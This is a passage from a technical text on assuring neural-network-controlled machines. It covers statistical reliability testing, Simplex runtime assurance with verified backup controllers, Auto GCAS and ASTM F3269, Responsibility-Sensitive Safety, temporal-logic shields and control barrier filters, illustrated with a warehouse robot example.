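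They also examined a possible shortcut, in which developers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as developers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and fixing bugs improves reliability more slowly over time. Bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

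They also calculated the probability that a system will keep working after a failure-free test. An observer who knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 3,000 failure-free hours, the robot would have an even chance of failing in the next 3,000. A much stronger conclusion requires strong evidence from sources other than the test.

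### Counting evidence from before the test

Engineers usually have evidence besides test results, such as a verified backup or experience with similar products, and Bayesian inference combines the two. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details of the prior that they made up.

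Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief. The assessor might be 90% confident, before any road test, that a car's failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The method then searches all priors consistent with this belief for the one that gives the least favourable result. For a failure-free test, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above the claimed limit p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. If θ is the initial confidence, the confidence after n failure-free miles is

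θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that an automated car causes no more fatalities per mile than human drivers, a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than humans would need 69 million, but one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. For the robot, a 90% belief in a rate of 10⁻⁹ per encounter would reduce the test from 30 million encounters to about 7.5 million, which is still far more than a warehouse is likely to manage.

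After one fatality, the method needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 1.15 billion for a conventional prior that treats all rates as equally likely. Software updates also require more driving. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles, the new version must drive another 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse, or 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure. The 170 million is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor's strong belief in the engineering goal applied only to the old version.

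Later work addresses flaws in the test data. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for tests in which one failure makes the next more likely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies failure logs that don't distinguish false alarms from misses.

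Leaving out the type of failure can make even a cautious assessor's result too optimistic. Suppose a monitor fails once after a long clean run, and the assessor has assumed only that its total failure rate cannot be zero. If the log records just "one failure", enough further success restores the assessor's confidence. If it records a miss, the least favourable prior may be one under which a good monitor would practically never miss. The miss then proves that the monitor is bad, and no amount of further success restores confidence. Assessors can avoid this only if they can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure.

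Even sorting failures into types can be difficult. When a monitor stops a vehicle, analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise to decide whether the stop was a false alarm.

### Simulation and tests of rare dangerous events

Simulation can also supply the encounters. Butler and Finelli noted, as an exception to their result, that testers can check a system that rarely receives inputs if they can run each test much faster than real time. The robot meets only 10 people an hour. If a computer can simulate an encounter in one second, 100 computers can run 30 million in three and a half days.

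But the result then depends on whether simulated people look and move like real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made this point more generally. When cheap computing lets testers run almost any number of tests, the main doubts concern the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer was right.

Testers can also save effort by concentrating on rare dangerous situations. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a crouching person, and the robot only ever fails with crouching people. Then 30 million ordinary encounters include only 30,000 that could reveal a failure. Testers could stage those 30,000 directly and show that the robot fails in fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Multiplying that rate by the 1 in 1,000 frequency of such encounters gives the target of 10⁻⁷. By the same reasoning, testers can oversample dangerous situations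 in a simulator and then give each failure less weight, a method called importance sampling.

These calculations need a reliable figure for how often people crouch, and they leave out dangers that nobody thought to stage. ISO 21448 requires evidence about unknown scenarios as well as known ones, which is partly why carmakers still test over long distances on real roads. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce this driving, including simulation, scenario tests, Bayesian statistics and redundancy. They found that all ten had gaps or other serious shortcomings and that none could fully replace road tests.

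### Whether design faults have a failure rate

Some engineers reject numerical targets for software. They argue that software failures are systematic, so a program is either correct or incorrect. Littlewood and Strigini report in their 2011 review that some practitioners they respect consider such targets a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion, and would prefer better development practices. Others defend the existing aviation rules, which set no failure rate for software, arguing that nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ anyway.

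Littlewood and Strigini think that if engineers quantify every other risk, they should quantify the risk from software too. If the evidence supports only limited confidence, they would rather the calculation show this, so that society can decide whether to accept the risk. They also reject a fixed limit on what testing can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

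The better argument is that a failure rate is meaningful for a neural network. Although a network always gives the same answer to a given image, the images it receives vary. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. This probability is well defined for a given environment, and at 10⁻³ testers can measure it in an afternoon if they have enough independent images.

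For simple software, an alternative to a failure rate is the probability that the program has no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence for this kind of perfection rather than for any particular failure rate. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood use a related approach for pairs of channels that doesn't require evaluating the dependence between them.

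Suppose the robot's network fails in one encounter in 1,000, and an assessor is 99.9% sure that the scanner's program is perfect. Even if a faulty scanner failed every time the network did, the assessor's probability of a joint failure through a design fault would be at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁷ would take 99.99% certainty, which is hard to justify because, as Littlewood and Strigini complain, nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false. Perfection is at least conceivable for a few lines of code that compare a distance with a limit, whereas a network that detects people will certainly have some faults.

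## Switching to a verified backup controller

The laser scanner and its brake controller protect people from the warehouse robot's unverified neural network. This is an example of runtime assurance, which uses a verified monitor and a verified response to guard against an unverified component during operation. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), the safety proof gets no harder as the network becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain or replace the network.

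The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for process control.

### The parts of the Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has two controllers and a decision module that switches between them. The high-performance controller does the normal work and can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. The safety proof does not depend on how well it behaves. The backup controller is simpler and verified to keep the system safe, but it usually does the job less well or not at all. The decision module, which engineers also verify, checks the system's state at regular intervals and selects which controller's commands reach the motors. Unlike a safety filter, which corrects individual commands, it switches to a different controller.

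In the warehouse, the network is the high-performance controller, and the backup cuts the motors and applies the brakes. The decision module reads the scanner and the wheel speed every 0.1 seconds. A crash in the network's software must not disable the backup or the decision module, so engineers either run these two parts on separate hardware or isolate them from the network on a shared computer. A group at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa did the second with a hypervisor.

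### Recoverable states and the switching rule

The decision module has to act before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

Engineers therefore work with two sets of states. The safe set contains every state in which the system is not violating a safety limit at that moment, so it includes the car just before it hits the wall. The recoverable set is smaller. It contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system in the safe set for ever. (Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for the smaller one.)

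For the robot, the state is its speed v and its clearance d, the distance to the nearest object ahead. The state is recoverable if the backup can stop the robot within that distance:

d ≥ 0.3v + v² / (2 × 1.5).

The robot needs 1.93 m to stop from 2 m/s and 0.63 m from 1 m/s, so a situation with a person 1.5 m ahead is recoverable only at the lower speed. Strictly, the state must also include how long ago the backup applied the brakes, because a robot that is already braking needs less room.

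At each check, the decision module evaluates every state the system could reach before the next check, whatever the network commands. If all of these states are recoverable, the network keeps control. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

A short induction proves that this rule works. If the system is in a recoverable state at one check and the network keeps control, the rule ensures that the state will still be recoverable at the next check. The state also stays recoverable if the backup takes over, because engineers defined the set of recoverable states so that the backup never leaves it. The same reasoning applies at every later check. Since every recoverable state is safe, a system that starts in one always stays safe.

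*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives a slightly more permissive rule. The state at the next check has to be recoverable, but the states before it only have to be safe, because the backup cannot take over until that check.

### When the robot has to switch

Suppose the network can accelerate the robot at up to 1 m/s², even past its normal limit of 2 m/s. In the 0.1 seconds before the next check, the robot could travel 2 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.205 m and reach 2.1 m/s. It would then travel 2.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 m while the backup reacts and 2.1² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.47 m while braking. The total is about 2.31 m, so at 2 m/s the decision module has to switch to the backup when the clearance falls to that distance.

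This is nearly 0.4 m more than the stopping distance. Engineers can reduce the difference by checking more often. With a check every 0.05 seconds, the robot could wait to switch until the clearance was 2.12 m. They can also have the decision module receive each command before it takes effect. If the network commands the robot only to continue at 2 m/s, the module can test that command instead of the worst possible one, and a clearance of 2.13 m is enough.

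The guarantee is only as good as the assumptions behind these figures.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| The model includes every movement that can occur | A person walks towards the robot or steps out from behind a shelf |
| The measured state is correct and up to date | The scanner's reading arrives late |
| The backup performs as verified | The floor is wet and the wheels slide |
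| The checks happen on time and the switch works | The computer is overloaded, or a relay sticks |

The calculation assumed that the person stands still. Suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, and the clearance is just above 2.31 m at one check, so the backup takes over at the next. In the worst case the robot needs 1.8 seconds to stop, and the person would cover 2.52 m in that time. They would collide while the robot was still moving at about 1.7 m/s. To stop before the person reaches it, the robot would need a clearance of 4.83 m. Slowing to 1 m/s would reduce this to about 2.4 m, so aisles where people walk could have a lower speed limit. Blind corners need a lower limit too, because a person who steps out 1 m ahead can make the state unrecoverable between one check and the next.

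A late reading is also dangerous. If the scanner's data are 0.2 seconds old, the robot has moved 0.4 m since the measurement. When the decision module reads 2.31 m, the real clearance is 1.91 m, and the robot needs 1.93 m even if it brakes immediately. Engineers therefore have to set a maximum age for the data, add the distance the robot can travel in that time to the threshold, and make the robot stop if the data are any older.

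The measured state is a bigger problem when it comes from another neural network. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models. Neural perception would supply an explicit description of the surrounding objects for reasoning and monitoring. They warn against treating this description as unquestionably true, since perception errors carry over into it.

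### Handing control back

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the high-performance controller in the original Simplex architecture stayed off after a switch until a person re-enabled it. Restarting by hand is a nuisance for a robot that may have to stop every few hours, so designers usually want the system to resume by itself.

The safety proof allows the network to resume control as soon as it would pass the switching test, but the test alone is a poor rule for handing control back. A robot standing still passes it with only 4 cm of clearance, so the network could move it towards a person in a series of small jerks. Rapid switching between controllers, known as chatter, also wears out brakes and motors.

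Designers avoid this by making the condition for handing back control stricter than the condition for taking over. Hobbs and colleagues call such a design latched, meaning that the backup keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition, such as a fixed waiting time or an operator's approval. For example, the backup might keep control until the robot has had 3 m of clearance for two seconds.

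Phan and colleagues tried two conditions for returning control from the backup to the network. The first is that the network, when simulated for several steps, would not trigger another switch. The second is that the distance to obstacles is larger than the switching threshold by some margin. They used the second condition for a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup takes over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 m to an obstacle, and it returns control at 0.81 m. They found that the exact settings made little difference.

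### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The best operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting to human-piloted aircraft in autumn 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

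Auto GCAS works like Simplex, with the pilot as the high-performance controller. Its backup controller performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow during this manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. It starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path reaches a safety buffer above the terrain.

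The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off.

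To find out when an activation would count as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that an activation is acceptable if activating 1.5 seconds later would have been too late to clear the ground.

The rescue shows that the method can work in service with a primary controller that nobody could verify. It does not give a failure rate, and the problem is easier than the robot's in some ways, because mountains don't move and engineers can map them in advance. Hobbs and colleagues mention that test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable. If that figure means one failure in 50 demands, the system is very useful behind a competent pilot who seldom needs help, but the same reliability would be much too low for the robot's scanner, which must fail no more than once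 in 10,000 encounters.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standards body ASTM standardized this approach in F3269, initially for unmanned aircraft. The standard is meant to allow approval of an aircraft containing a complex function that developers cannot verify to existing standards, provided they rigorously verify the safety monitor, the decision logic and the backup. The second edition, F3269-21, also allows designs that filter commands instead of switching controllers.

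F3269 allows several backups, each for a different danger, such as the ground, other aircraft or a no-fly zone. The decision logic then has to choose between backups when two dangers arise together. One experimental design that Hobbs and colleagues describe handles the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground. The warehouse robot needs a similar priority if it meets a person in a fire door, where it should stop for the person first and then clear the doorway.

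*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) notes that such standards increasingly recommend runtime assurance for untrusted functions, but that several difficulties remain. Engineers have to decide where the complex function begins and ends, specify what the monitor should look for, and keep the decision logic from becoming complex itself.

### Retraining the network while the backup is in control

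If the robot hands control back to an unchanged network, the network may repeat the command that caused the switch. In the Neural Simplex architecture, the network learns from the mistake while the backup is in control. At each step, the software records the command the network would have given and simulates its effect, while the robot follows the backup's command. If the network's command would have made the state unrecoverable, the training algorithm applies a large penalty.

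Phan and colleagues tested this in simulation on the rover, which had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, during which the network received about 71,000 updates. They then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting positions. It gave an unrecoverable command in 100 of these runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards, while the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. However, the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so these figures mainly show that the network had learned that particular course.

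The second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously, and the device cannot take insulin back, so the backup can only turn off the pump. A state is recoverable if blood sugar would stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and it gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates it gave none. The guarantee covers only low blood sugar, because turning off the pump cannot lower high blood sugar.

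A third experiment compared two ways of training a network to balance a pole upright. In one, the backup's command replaced each unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own unrecoverable command. Networks trained the first way gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, and those trained the second way gave none. A network can therefore come to depend on the backup if its mistakes are corrected during training without a penalty.

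The safety proof still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the network. But the TR 5469 scheme puts the robot's network at level C, which requires training to finish before operation. Such a restriction is practical because performance can drop early in retraining. The rover's average score was slightly lower after its first 20,000 updates than before retraining, although it later improved greatly. A similar drop might make a warehouse robot stop more often and disrupt other traffic.

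### Finding the recoverable set

The robot's recoverable set follows from a formula with two variables, but the set is harder to find for most systems. If engineers had no formula and divided each variable into 100 values, they would have to examine 10,000 combinations for the robot and 10³² for an F-16 model with 16 variables.

Designers usually look for a smaller set of states that they can prove to be recoverable. One method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that always decreases while the backup is in control. A system that starts below a given level of this quantity stays below it, so if all the states below that level are safe, they are also recoverable. The resulting set may leave out many recoverable states, which is safe but makes the backup take over earlier than necessary.

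Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, measured the downside of this caution for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of a planned path. The high-performance controller was a neural network. The backup controller drove the robot at up to 0.5 m/s and steered it towards a point on the path 1 m ahead.

To estimate the recoverable set, they simulated the backup from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths. Within the region they selected, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path. They subtracted 0.05 m for the distance it could travel between checks. After a switch, the backup kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest time it had needed to return to the path. They then ran each controller 30 times on a simulated track with sharp corners.

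| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained network with backup | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained network with backup | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

The backup kept the robot within the 1 m limit with both networks. But with the undertrained network, the robot went 0.936 m from the path, much farther than the 0.681 m predicted in simulation, because the random paths had not included such sharp corners. The recoverable set was estimated from samples, so the induction proof did not strictly apply, and the robot stayed within the limit only because some margin remained.

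Performance was also disappointing. With the backup in place, the trained network was no faster than the backup alone and strayed farther from the path, but on a gently curving track it was slightly faster, at 0.543 m/s against 0.498 m/s. Jäger and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the small recoverable set and the long wait before the network could resume control.

The same group addressed both problems in a later design. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) divide the possible states into small cells and calculate bounds on every path the backup could take from each cell. They accept a cell only if all these paths stay within 1 m of the planned route and end in a central region where the backup is provably stable. They repeat this for different degrees of curvature, so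 the decision module can use the set of cells accepted for the bends just ahead instead of a smaller set that is valid for every bend.

The new design also has more than one backup controller, and the network keeps control as long as any of them could recover the robot. After a switch to a backup, the network resumes control once the robot enters the central region, with no fixed wait. Each check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The proof still covers only simplified equations of motion, so the researchers used a more realistic simulator to determine how far ahead the module had to predict on a real robot.

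Other researchers are automating the design of the backup controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a method for generating a family of backup controllers, each for a different interval between checks, and a policy for switching among them when computing resources are limited.

### Checking each plan instead of proving the backup

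Another option is to avoid calculating the whole recoverable set. Auto GCAS does this by predicting one manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) extends the idea to unverified backups.

The decision module always stores a plan, which is a sequence of commands that keeps the system safe indefinitely. For a warehouse robot, the plan could be to brake and then stay still. At each step, the network outputs a command, and the backup controller generates the commands that would bring the system to safety afterwards. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the system carries out the network's command and stores the rest as its new plan. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the old plan.

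The safety of this design can also be proved by induction. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another that has passed the check. After one step of a safe plan, the remaining steps are still safe. The proof therefore requires the decision module and its model of the system to be correct, but not the backup. If the backup fails to find a safe plan when one exists, the system loses some performance but remains safe.

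Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When these networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of the aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet.

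With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but overcautious. They kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly as close as 1,600 feet and take much straighter routes. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. Black-Box Simplex kept a separation of 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

A margin of half a foot is acceptable only if the model is exact, and these simulations included no wind or sensor error. The required 1,500 feet is, however, three times the usual limit for a near mid-air collision. Computing time is another concern. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor would simulate 15 aircraft at less than four times real time. In the two seconds between decisions, it could check only about seven seconds of flight. Checking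 longer plans would take more processors. Without them, the aircraft would often have to fall back on an old plan.

A second test used ground robots that obeyed simpler equations, which made uncertainty easier to include. For seven robots, the decision module could calculate in about two milliseconds all the positions that small disturbances might lead to. In a run with 12 robots and no disturbances, the module rejected ten proposed plans. The closest approach was 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

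### Tasks without a simple backup

All these designs need a way to stay safe without the learned component. The warehouse robot can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep moving, can circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft can coast in an orbit that avoids its neighbour.

Sometimes a backup controller is safe only if another part of the system switches to its backup too. Phan, Yang and colleagues studied a rover that must never run out of power. When its battery is low, the backup mission planner sends it to the last charging station it visited. This works only if the return trip uses no more energy than the trip out, which the backup navigation controller guarantees but the high-performance one does not. Mission planning and navigation therefore have to switch to their backups together. Two independent Simplex systems could leave the rover stranded.

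The backup is hardest to build when it has to continue the whole task. Fenn and colleagues discuss a related design in which a conventional channel takes over from the learned one for some inputs. They point out that if the conventional channel has to do everything the learned one does, it is also a complex function and just as hard to assure. If a simple controller can do the job well enough, Hobbs and colleagues advise using it alone, since runtime assurance adds cost and more parts that can fail.

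Runtime assurance is therefore most useful when staying safe is much simpler than doing the job well, as it is for the warehouse robot. Perception tasks often lack this advantage. For example, reliably detecting that a network has missed a tumour in a scan requires solving the hard part of finding tumours. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) nonetheless applies the architecture to perception.

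## Limiting the commands the AI can issue

Each time the backup takes over from the warehouse robot's network, the robot stops working for a while, even if the network's command needed only a small correction. A safety filter leaves the network in control and changes each unsafe command to a nearby safe one. If the network commands 2 m/s where the safe limit is 1.5 m/s, the robot drives at 1.5 m/s and keeps working. The simplest filters are fixed limits on a single number, and the most capable solve an optimisation problem at every time step. The more capable filters interfere less, but engineers have to model more of the robot and its surroundings to build them.

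### Fixed limits and limits that depend on the state

A clamp replaces any command outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. It needs no model at run time, but it guarantees only that the command stays in range, so engineers have to establish separately that the range is safe. For robots that work in contact with people, *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the specification ISO/TS 15066 lists the force, pressure and energy that the human body can tolerate. A list of permitted actions is the same kind of limit for a software agent.

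A fixed limit has to suit the worst situation. If a person can step out 0.5 m ahead of the robot, the robot can stop in time only if it is moving at about 0.85 m/s or less. A fixed limit would therefore hold it to that speed even in empty aisles. The network would then merely imitate its limiter, a risk described in clause 10.2.3 of TR 5469.

The limit can instead depend on the situation. For example, the robot might be allowed 2 m/s when its clearance is more than 1.5 m and have to stop otherwise. But TR 5469 cautions that limits based only on the current input rarely suit systems that respond slowly to commands. At 2 m/s the robot needs 1.93 m to stop, so a stop command issued at 1.5 m comes too late. A safe limit has to take speed into account as well as clearance, so engineers need a model of how the robot brakes.

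### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a road, a safe limit also depends on how other drivers brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye addressed this in 2017 with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules written as formulas. The best-known rule gives the smallest safe gap to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B).

Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *w* the speed of the leading car. The rule assumes that the follower takes time *ρ* to respond, accelerates at most at *a* during that time and then brakes at least at *b*, while the leader brakes at most at *B*. If the obstacle is stationary and the follower does not accelerate while responding, the formula reduces to the robot's stopping distance.

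The car's planner may issue any command while the gap is larger than d. Once the gap is too small, the car must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again. Similar rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked.

Engineers only have to assume limits on how hard other drivers can brake or accelerate, not predict what they will do. If all road users follow the rules and stay within these limits, they do not collide. If another road user breaks the rules, a collision is possible, but the automated car will not have caused it.

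The guarantee depends on the chosen bounds. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the follower can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, and the leader can brake at up to 8 m/s². Assuming the follower will brake at 4 m/s² or more gives a safe gap of 79 m, which other drivers will keep cutting into. Assuming 6 m/s² or more reduces the gap to 39 m, but then a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s² can cause a crash.

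### Shields built from temporal logic

Some safety rules concern the order of events rather than distances. For example, the robot must not stop in a fire door, so it should enter the doorway only if it will be able to leave. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. The fire door rule becomes "always, if the robot is in the doorway, then at the next step it is not in the doorway."

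A program can turn the rule into a shield, a filter that blocks every action that could lead to a violation. Engineers first describe the robot and its surroundings as a finite set of states. The program then models the problem as a game in which the robot moves and the surroundings respond in the worst possible way. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied this method to learned controllers in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018).

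The program works backwards from the states that break the rule. In the doorway example, the robot is trapped if people occupy the spaces on both sides. The program marks as unsafe every state from which the robot cannot avoid being trapped, repeating this until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that keep the robot in the unmarked states, whatever the people do. The robot may therefore enter the doorway with one person nearby, because it can always leave on the other side, but it has to wait if two people are close enough to block both sides.

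The robot then obeys the rule forever, provided the model includes everything that can happen. The main obstacle is the model's size. If the robot and three people can each be in any of 50 places, the model has 6.25 million states, even if it leaves out everyone's speed.

### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions avoid dividing the world into separate states. Engineers choose a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive on the recoverable set and negative outside it. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

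dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The condition limits how fast the safety margin h can shrink. If γ is 1 per second, a margin of 3 m may shrink at up to 3 m/s, but a margin of 0.5 m may shrink at only 0.5 m/s. At zero it may not shrink at all. It follows that h never falls below its starting value multiplied by e^(−γt), so a system that starts in the recoverable set stays there.

Many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the AI's by solving

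minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh,

with u also limited to what the motors and brakes can do. For many machines dh/dt is a linear function of the command. The problem is then a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. If there is only one constraint, p·u ≥ q, and the motors are strong enough, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use an explicit solution. A command that violates the constraint becomes

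u = u_AI + (q − p·u_AI) p / ‖p‖².

For the warehouse robot facing a stationary obstacle, a suitable function is its clearance minus its stopping distance:

h = d − 0.3v − v²/3.

The clearance d shrinks at the rate v, and the speed v changes at the rate a, the acceleration that the network commands. Therefore

dh/dt = −v − (0.3 + 2v/3)a,

and the barrier condition becomes an upper limit on acceleration:

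a ≤ (γh − v) / (0.3 + 2v/3).

The table gives this limit at 2 m/s with γ = 1 per second.

| Clearance | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3.07 m | 0.65 m/s² |
| 3.93 m | 2.00 m | 0 |
| 3 m | 1.07 m | −0.57 m/s² |
| 1.93 m | 0 | −1.22 m/s² |

At 5 m the network can still command a slight acceleration. At 3 m the robot has to brake at 0.57 m/s² or more, and the filter doesn't change a command to brake harder than that. The required braking never exceeds the 1.5 m/s² that the brakes can provide, so every state in the recoverable set has a permitted command.

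The function h has to include speed. If h were only the clearance d, dh/dt would be −v, which the robot cannot change instantly, so the filter could not enforce the condition. The calculation assumes that acceleration follows the command without delay. If the command takes 0.3 seconds to act, the filter should use the robot's predicted position, and the required braking at 3 m rises to 0.70 m/s².

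The constant γ determines how early the filter acts. Hobbs and colleagues describe a choice between intervening gradually, well inside the recoverable set, and intervening abruptly near its edge. With γ = 5 per second, the robot could hold 2 m/s until its clearance fell to 2.33 m, which is almost the same as the distance at which the Simplex design switches to full braking.

### Measured safety and lost performance

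*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) measured this trade-off on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to walk at a commanded velocity without any part of its body entering areas that represented people. The barrier filter treated the robot as a disc of radius 0.4 m that could change velocity instantly. The table shows the results of 4,096 runs for each design. The return measures how well the robot walked.

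| Design | Runs without a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2428 |
| Barrier filter, γ = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2182 |
| Barrier filter, γ = 1 | 99.71% | 2362 |
| Barrier filter, γ = 5 | 94.80% | 2373 |
| FAITH, a learned filter | 99.95% | 2365 |

The most cautious of these barrier settings cut violations from about one run in five to one in 2,000 and reduced the return by 10%. With γ = 1, the loss of return was under 3%, but violations were about six times as common. At γ = 5, the filter acts so late that the robot's inertia, which the model ignores, probably matters much more. FAITH matched the safest barrier filter with little loss of return, but it relies on a learned estimate of future harm, and Zhang and colleagues state that it has no formal guarantee.

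A filter can even improve performance. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a filter called AEGIS to a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In simulated tasks with obstacles, the filter raised the proportion of runs without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% and the proportion of completed tasks from 50.9% to 68.1%. The unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then got in its way.

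These figures are for an arm that could move its gripper but not rotate it. When it could also rotate the gripper, 68.9% of runs were free of collisions. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) retested AEGIS in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* and found a similar rate of 64.69%.

### When the model is wrong

AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet collisions occurred in more than a fifth of the runs. The proof assumes that the system has found the right obstacle and enclosed it in an ellipsoid. The perception software sometimes chose the wrong object, misjudged the obstacle's position or underestimated its size. The filter also covered only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit something.

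The model of the machine can be wrong too. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) learned models of simulated drones from flight data and added a safety margin meant to cover 95% of the prediction errors. With newly trained controllers, the margin covered as little as 3% of the errors. The flight data came from a controller whose commands hardly varied, so the learning algorithm could not separate the effects of the motors, and for one motor the learned effect had the wrong direction. Adding larger random variations to the commands during data collection raised typical coverage to between 88% and 96%.

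When Kushwaha and Biron made a drone 5% heavier, it dropped below its minimum altitude in every run, even when the filter used the simulator's own equations for the normal weight. The motors could change their thrust by only 10%, and the extra weight used up half of that.

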